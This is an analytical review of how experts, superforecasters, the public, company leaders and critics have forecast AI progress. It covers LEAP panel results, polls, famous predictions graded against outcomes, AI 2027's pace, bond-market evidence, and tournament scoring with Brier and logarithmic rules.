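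In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, FRI asked about AGI, time horizons and the effect of AI on society. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would recognize AGI before 2100, and their median dates were close, at 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The two groups differed more on other questions.

| Question (April–May 2026) | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
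|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

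(The first two rows give median forecasts, and the others give the share of each group that chose the answer.)

The two forecasts about time horizons imply very different rates of progress. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so a forecast of 3 to 3.5 hours by December implies a doubling roughly every seven to eight months. The median expert then allowed four more years to reach eight hours, which is fewer than one and a half further doublings. That implies the doubling time would rise to more than three years. For superforecasters it would rise to about 20 months, and for the public to nearly eight years. Panelists seem to have followed the trend for a few months ahead and then expected it to fade, without a stated reason, though some may have doubted that METR would still be able to measure such horizons. Before the survey closed, METR estimated the time horizon of a preview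 of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Superforecasters also put AGI 19 years after the eight-hour milestone. They evidently expected AI to handle a day's programming reliably long before it could outperform strong professionals in every office job. That view is coherent, so a short timeline for one capability need not come with a short timeline for AGI.

FRI asked about AI's social impact using the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, Level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at Level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of being at Level 9 and an 11% chance of being at Level 10. Superforecasters' figures were almost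 the same. Among people who had also taken part in the first wave, the mean level was 8.06 for experts, 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public.

Forecasts within each group vary widely around these averages. Sarma and colleagues note that in 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers LEAP's fourth wave, from late 2025, which included forecasts of the best AI score on a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected that score to reach 33% by the end of 2030, a level a new OpenAI model matched soon after the survey closed. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60%.

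A panelist's profession explains little of this. In the first three waves, FRI made 408 pairwise comparisons among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. However, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Both findings may be right. Explosive growth is a more extreme prospect than most of what LEAP asks about, and only 20 of the panel's industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia when it began. If staff at those companies hold unusual views, those views would largely be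 hidden in the results for LEAP's industry group.

### Predicted votes reported as probabilities

One of LEAP's first questions was about three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves hard problems in a new way. In the first results, which FRI published in November 2025, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

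FRI asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match when 2030 ends. The answers were therefore predicted vote shares, not estimates of the chance of either scenario. FRI chose to settle the question by the panel's later judgment because no official statistic will record whether progress was rapid.

A predicted share cannot be turned into a probability without more information. One expert might answer 23% because they are sure that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case, which 23% of the panel will call rapid. Another might give the same answer because they see a 23% chance of a breakthrough so clear that the whole panel will call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. The first expert sees no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, while the second sees a 23% chance. A third expert who is 90% sure that a narrow majority will choose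 it might answer 52%.

The error came to light on the Effective Altruism Forum, where FRI had announced the panel in *Introducing LEAP*. A reader first complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since in it AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Some panelists, by contrast, had thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. About a week later the same reader pointed out that nobody had asked the experts for a probability. One of the report's authors had defended presenting the figures as probabilities, arguing that a crowd's prediction of its own verdict can be used as a probability. A blogger who writes as titotal then took up the argument. By early December FRI had revised the report. A comment on the announcement quotes the new wording, which says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the rapid scenario fits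 best.

The correction doesn't change the data, but it rules out a convenient summary of them. It also affects FRI's comparison of the 23% with company leaders' forecasts of human-level AI within a few years.

The AGI question in the eighth wave still relies on the panel's judgment, but it asks for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree, so the answer can be read as a probability. Respondents must still guess how other people will apply the definition. FRI planned to run LEAP for three years, so there may be no panel left to vote by 2050.

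### What the public expects and what it wants

In LEAP's first three waves, the public sample's median forecast implied less AI progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and more in 21%. For instance, the public sample expected AI to assist in 10% of American work hours by 2030, while the experts expected 18%. Most of the public participants have taken part in earlier research, and they are more engaged than average. Weighting can correct for their age or education but not for their interest in surveys.

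Opinion polls reach a more typical public, but they usually ask about something other than what people expect from AI. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% were content with the pace and that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60.

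Respondents who say AI is moving "too fast" are comparing its speed with the speed they would like, not forecasting its progress. Someone who expects little from AI before 2037 can still find the pace too fast, perhaps because even modest systems threaten their job, and someone who expects superhuman AI next year can welcome it. Two people whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed both expected fast progress but felt differently about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, pictured self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night and feared for truckers' work. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, said the speed "doesn't really bother me".

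So the poll does not conflict with LEAP's finding that the public expects slower progress than experts do, because people can expect relatively slow progress and still want it to be slower. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That concern depends on how bad a failure would be as well as how soon it might come.

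Other polls on the desired pace of AI development had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most were worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI. AI researchers expect more progress than the public on average, but *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Their support for this does not show how soon they think advanced AI will arrive.

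Questions about pace also don't show whether people know what AI can already do. Two people may both say AI is moving too fast when one is thinking of a chatbot from 2023 and the other of a system that finishes a week's programming. To find out what people know, a survey would have to test it before asking about the future, for example by asking how long a task the best models can complete. Without such a test, a low forecast from the public may reflect either doubt about future progress or ignorance of past progress. New information could correct the ignorance immediately, but it might not change the doubt.

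All of these figures on public opinion come from the United States. AP-NORC asked specifically about AI development there, and FRI weights its public sample to match the American population, so neither survey shows what people think in countries with different labor markets or less exposure to AI companies.

### Who takes part and who counts as an expert

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. That is a respectable rate for a survey of this size; AI Impacts contrasts it with the 4% that O'Donovan and colleagues achieved in a larger survey of AI researchers in 2025. But non-respondents outnumber respondents by more than five to one, so how well the results represent the whole field depends mostly on whether the two groups hold similar views.

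AI Impacts looked for signs that the researchers who answered its survey did not represent those it contacted. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so correcting for their lower participation would make the forecast dates slightly earlier. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the last page.

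It is harder to check whether people's opinions influenced who replied. Only 10.3% of respondents had given a great deal of thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers cannot account for most of the sample. Respondents who had thought about it little or very little gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the full sample. This is good evidence about the risk questions but weaker evidence about the timelines, because a researcher who considers human-level AI a fantasy has a reason to ignore an email about the future of AI progress, and these checks would not detect that. Sarma and colleagues also warn that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field's potential.

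Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), who all work for OpenAI, report in *Science at the Frontier* that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents were academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Scientists who find AI useless rarely sign up for such a plan, so the figure cannot be extended to scientists in general.

The choice of experts can change a timeline as much as the wording of the question does. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who volunteered for its 2025 forecasting exercise gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The published researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had given 2047 for a milestone that also includes physical tasks. Some of the difference comes from the definitions, and some from how each group found its respondents.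 People who volunteer for a forecasting exercise on AI have usually thought about the subject for longer than researchers who fill in a paid questionnaire, and many took an interest because they already expected rapid change.

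## What company leaders, investors and critics have predicted

People who volunteer public predictions about AI tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which collects public statements since the 1950s, puts the difference at roughly a decade. Someone who expects nothing unusual has little reason to announce it, so famous predictions are a poor guide to what the field believed. But these predictions have named authors and often deadlines, so we can compare them with what happened.

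### The first decades of AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the line to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a history of AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, traced it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. He was therefore predicting what machines could technically do and still expected people to have jobs, but the prediction was wrong. He made a forecast that is easier to check in a 1957 talk, when he said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion 40 years after the talk.

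In *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. One researcher who had spent time with Darrach said the article described robot demonstrations that never took place. In 1967, Minsky had written that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially" solved within a generation. That was also far too optimistic, but a generation is several times longer than three to eight years.

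Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser describes, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% correctly expected it to take more than 50.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in 95 public predictions of human-level AI. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. They discuss one possible explanation, that such a date benefits the forecaster because it is near enough to make current work seem important but too far away for anyone to check soon. For example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machine intelligence would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, 16 years later. By 1970, he was predicting that a machine would surpass every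 human intellect in about 1994, 24 years later.

The study also concluded, because of an error, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. After Armstrong regrouped the data, 36% of all predictions still placed strong AI 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among researchers working specifically on AGI and 27% among other AI researchers. This clustering is a reason to distrust "10 to 25 years" as a default answer, but it doesn't make any particular date wrong. The median date in the original dataset was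 2030, which few people would now dismiss.

### Eight recent predictions

jessicata, in *2025 in AI predictions*, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) have graded several of the predictions in this table.

| Prediction | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | 2021 | Missed, if the test is radiologists' jobs |
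| Elon Musk, 2024: AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed, and still unmet 11 months later |
| Sam Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents may join the workforce this year | End of 2025 | Depends on the threshold |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Probably missed; the delay depends on which code counts |
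| Eric Schmidt, April 2025: AI will replace most programmers within a year | April 2026 | Missed |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025: world-class AI mathematicians will emerge within a year | July 2026 | Met for solving problems, to within about two months |
| Gary Marcus: Schmidt's forecast about mathematics is "pure fantasy" | July 2026 | Wrong about solving problems |
| Gary Marcus, 2025: no system will solve more than four tasks on an agreed list this year | End of 2025 | Correct |

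Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" and advised against training more of them. AI Forecast Ledger grades the effect on jobs. The number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and a shortage persists. A headcount doesn't measure who reads scans more accurately, so it can't settle Hinton's forecast. But it does show that the advice was bad, because a medical student who followed it in 2016 would have given up a career in which demand now exceeds supply.

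Amodei, who heads Anthropic, did not say which code the 90% referred to. Counting every line written anywhere would include large amounts that nobody uses. jessicata preferred to count code that big technology companies adopt, and marked the prediction false because AI probably wrote less than 90% of it, but did not measure the share. Readers of the list noted that Amodei had been talking about jobs, which suggests he meant economically useful code. According to a transcript in *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, Schmidt, who was Google's chief executive until 2011, said in April 2025 that AI was generating 10 to 20% of the code in research programs at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If that was accurate, the share would have had to grow at least fourfold in five months to reach 90%.

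Altman's prediction is even harder to grade. AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed. But *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of more than $500 million in annualized revenue for its programming agent Claude Code by September 2025. Agents that offered to book trips or order food struggled to attract users. Some programmers were handing substantial work to agents that year, but most other office workers were not.

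Musk repeated the superintelligence forecast in 2025 with a new deadline, saying it might happen that year and, if not, "next year for sure". That gives AI until the end of 2026 to become smarter than any human at anything. In November, the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an ordinary employee.

Schmidt made one of the worst predictions in the table and one of the best within about three months. At a summit in Washington on April 10, 2025, he predicted that AI would replace most programmers within a year, according to SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. More than a year later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were still estimating when a company would sooner dismiss its human engineers than give up AI. Schmidt's mathematics forecast was much more accurate. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility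 that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. On July 19 an Anthropic employee announced that Claude had settled the Jacobian conjecture, which dates to 1939 according to Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026). The Navier–Stokes solution followed in September and the Riemann proof in November.

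Between the July and September results, Schneier and Rafi (2026) wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", but granted that AI was producing stunning results at the level of PhD researchers. Schmidt had forecast something close to this in April 2025, when he predicted that AI would match the best graduate students within a year. Mathematicians also decide which questions deserve attention, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. By a standard that includes this work, AI is not yet a world-class mathematician.

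Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a longtime critic of current AI methods. Todd reports his "pure fantasy" remark but not the argument behind it. In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Marcus doubted a similar prediction about Nobel-level science, partly because he thought AI had no firm grasp of logic, causal reasoning or originality. That reason has held up poorly, at least in mathematics, where Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reported in May that researchers had begun to see glimpses of original thought. Marcus also correctly expected that people would still be choosing the research goals a year later. His correct prediction in the table left less room for dispute because it used a list of tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on in advance for a bet.

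### How fast reality has moved compared with AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. It describes AI progress in detail through 2027, when AI first automates all coding and then reaches superintelligence. It contains enough numbers for a different kind of grade, which measures speed instead of counting hits and misses. In a simplified form, the calculation is

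pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time it really took

A pace of 1 means that events kept up with the AI 2027 scenario, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI had reached that valuation by October, about six months after publication, so the pace was roughly a third. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion.

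In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo combined such figures into an overall pace of about 65% by averaging within categories and then across them. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ because categories contain different numbers of predictions. For example, if five predictions about computing power are on pace and one about valuations is at a third of the predicted pace, the average over the six predictions is 89%, while the average over the two categories is 67%. They prefer averaging by category because it keeps several closely related predictions from counting as separate successes.

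By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate had risen to about 75%. Todd puts the pace at 70 to 90% and notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario at that date.

Some of these grades depend on corrections that Lifland and Kokotajlo made after publication. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from their 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. AI's contribution to research was behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025. They graded their own work, but published a spreadsheet of the quantitative predictions and results so others can check the grades.

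At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029; at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the coming years, and adjusting for this moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These dates don't test the scenario's boldest claim, that progress speeds up enormously once AI does the research, because the graded predictions cover 2025, before that step. AI 2027 also described the forecasters' most likely path, which, as Todd points out, came earlier than their median, so a pace below 100% doesn't show that they were too optimistic overall.

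### Inside knowledge and promotion

Leaders of AI companies see models before the public does, but they also benefit when investors and recruits expect rapid progress. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that company heads have such strong motives to give short timelines that we should trust them no more than tobacco companies on the safety of tobacco. Eric Schmidt was skeptical of AI while he led Google, and Hackett (2017), in *Alphabet’s Eric Schmidt*, reports his admission that he "was proven completely wrong" about it. His skepticism doesn't contradict the commenter's argument, because Google then made its money from search advertising and didn't need anyone to expect human-level AI.

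Comparing predictions about capability with predictions about adoption helps to separate knowledge from promotion. Access to an unreleased model should help someone predict what public models will do in six months, but much less whether hospitals and offices will use them. A promoter has reason to exaggerate both, so greater accuracy about capability would suggest knowledge. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work autonomously for eight hours by mid-2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026 at a 50% success rate, though at 80% the best estimate that spring was only about three hours. Schmidt's two forecasts also fit the pattern, since he was nearly right about mathematics and far off about programmers' jobs. Musk's forecast does not fit, because it was about capability and was wrong. These cases are too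 few to show how much insiders know.

An optimistic forecast can still be useful if readers know how to correct for its bias. Todd found, for example, that events company leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. A deadline that moves back each time it passes, as Musk's did, is much less useful. The best evidence would come from people who see a company's internal data but have no stake in its success, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

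Critics have interests too, since a writer known for doubting AI loses some standing by conceding a point. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a "shell game" in which skeptics insist that nobody ever doubted AI could achieve its latest feat, then name another feat that would change their minds. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, even the most skeptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved Millennium Prize Problems.

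Skeptics sometimes have good reason to stop treating a task as a test of intelligence. Early AI researchers thought a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intellect, and Deep Blue showed they were wrong. People who now say mathematics is also a poor test may be right, but their case is stronger if they doubted the test before AI passed it.

### What investors' behavior reveals

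Sarma and colleagues consider investment one of the more informative inputs to forecasts, because investors make informed bets and lose money when they are wrong. But a company's price combines the chance of success with the size of the reward. If we ignore interest, a company with a 5% chance of being worth $10 trillion and a 95% chance of being worth nothing is worth $500 billion today, the same as a company certain to be worth $500 billion. An investor could also expect human-level AI within three years and still avoid AI shares, because competition might pass most of the gains to customers.

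Interest rates avoid the problem of guessing which company will win. In a standard economic model, the real interest rate is approximately

r = ρ + γg + λ

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer, and λ is the yearly risk of a catastrophe that would make savings useless. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Both a boom and a disaster should therefore push long-term rates up. With γ equal to 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% adds eight percentage points to the rate. If investors gave that boom only a 10% chance, it would add about 0.8 points to the rate for that year.

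Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which examines US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. Under an economic model like the one above, the fall means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

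The fall could have other explanations. Prices respond only to surprises, so if investors had expected an even better model, yields could fall after an impressive release. Workers who fear for their jobs may save more, which also lowers rates, even if the economy is about to grow quickly. The study's economic model treats everyone as one average saver, so it cannot represent this effect. Other economic news may also affect yields in the same weeks. Traders also have little reason to bet on outcomes that would leave their winnings worthless, such as extinction or an economy in which nobody needs money. The study is still evidence against the idea that bond markets were steadily pricing in an AI boom in 2023 and 2024, but it can't show what investors believe after the results of 2026.

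### Problems with lists of predictions

jessicata found that most of the predictions about 2025 on the list had overestimated AI, while Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated it. They looked at different people. jessicata collected notable public statements and acknowledges that people who make such statements are more likely to expect impressive results soon. Todd relied mostly on surveys and forecasting panels.

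Hit rates also don't account for how difficult the predictions were, so a forecaster can reach 100% by predicting only what is nearly certain. AI Forecast Ledger picks the "loudest" predictions, and only one of the five it has settled came true, a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Forecasts with stated probabilities are easier to grade fairly. Aidan McLau, for instance, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. jessicata marks this as false, but one miss is weak evidence against a 60% forecast, and OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution only nine months after the deadline.

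People who compile predictions may also have their own opinions. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu grades the predictions of a critic of the AI industry and discloses personal investments and a failed interview at an AI lab. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) sorts its entries into "falsified" and "open", with no category for predictions that came true. It also prints the *Life* quotation without mentioning that Minsky denied it.

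Even a careful list of predictions can favor one side through its rule for inclusion. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) covers 23 people whose deadlines had passed by August 28, 2026, and all but one had expected AI too soon. Keenable describes the page as a curated sample, but the deadline rule also tends to leave out people who expect slow progress, because they set distant deadlines. The researchers whose median date for AI solving a major open mathematics problem was 2054 have already proved about 28 years too late, but a list of expired deadlines would have no reason to include them until 2054.

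## How forecasts of AI progress have scored against results

Forecasting tournaments avoid the selection bias in lists of famous predictions, because the organizers choose the questions in advance and grade every answer. Participants also state probabilities, so the grades can reflect how confident they were. Enough questions have now been resolved, or their forecasts already exceeded, to compare several groups of forecasters, and the results seem to conflict. People who forecast 2025 benchmark scores a year ahead were about right, while most forecasts for 2026 or later were much too low.

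### Two scoring rules

For an event that either happens or doesn't, the Brier score is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. The logarithmic score uses only q, the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(q)

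A perfect score is again zero, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.69. The score has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance gets an infinite score if it happens.

Both rules give forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If someone thinks an event has a 30% chance, their expected Brier score for answering p is 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is lowest when p is 0.3. The rules differ mainly in how they treat forecasts close to zero or one.

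AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that in 2022 superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, which makes both groups look about equally bad. But their logarithmic scores are 3.77 and 2.45, and the gap of 1.32 is the logarithm of 3.7, the ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters'. That ratio is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, so it is the right measure of how far this one result should shift anyone's trust from the superforecasters to the experts.

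If AI had failed, the experts would have scored only slightly worse than the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.007 against 0.0005. Over many questions like this one, a forecaster who answers 8.6% scores better than one who answers 2.3%, under either scoring rule, if more than about one in 20 of the events happen.

### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, in roughly equal numbers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage deliberation in which participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. FRI wanted to see whether people with opposing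 views would persuade each other, and whether accuracy on near-term questions was associated with particular views about the distant future. Participants mostly failed to persuade each other.

Forecasters made their last changes on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

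| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

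Climate technology helps to explain the tie, because there both groups overestimated progress, whereas on AI they had underestimated it. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did in both areas, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Someone who saw only the AI questions might attribute the experts' accuracy to insight, when it came partly from a general expectation that their own field would move quickly.

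Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend algorithm.

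### Forecasts for 2025

A second test began two years later, with different people. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people, conducted between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most respondents found it through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI. Half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. Three-quarters saw a greater than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

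Epoch AI published the review of how they did. The forecast in the table is the median of the respondents' own median predictions.

| Question | When asked | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
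| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall. Two were nearly exact, one was somewhat high, one was somewhat low, and the forecast for Cybench, a hacking benchmark, was 20 points too low. Some respondents had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would draw scrutiny.

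The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was because it combined two groups whose errors went in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and around 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The median for both groups together was 40%. The 25% score came from OpenAI's internal tests and was somewhat generous, as the best score Epoch measured for o3 was 18.7%.

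The forecast for revenue was the furthest off. The survey gave respondents a starting figure that was too low because it relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The forecast would still have been too low with the correct starting figure, since many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year and it grew 4.8-fold.

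Respondents to the survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, marginally worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Many respondents who gave low probabilities for weapons thought models would struggle to invent truly new threats, which seems to have been correct. But they did not expect models to give substantial help to people with only basic training, which is also enough to raise the rating.

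Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If the group was well calibrated, about 80% of those ranges should contain it. The share was 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Respondents were therefore overconfident about revenue, which was also the question where their central forecast was worst.

### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

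LEAP, the monthly panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, asks about dates further ahead, and its forecasts have so far been much less accurate. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecasts were higher than most of the panel's. Todd reports that AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

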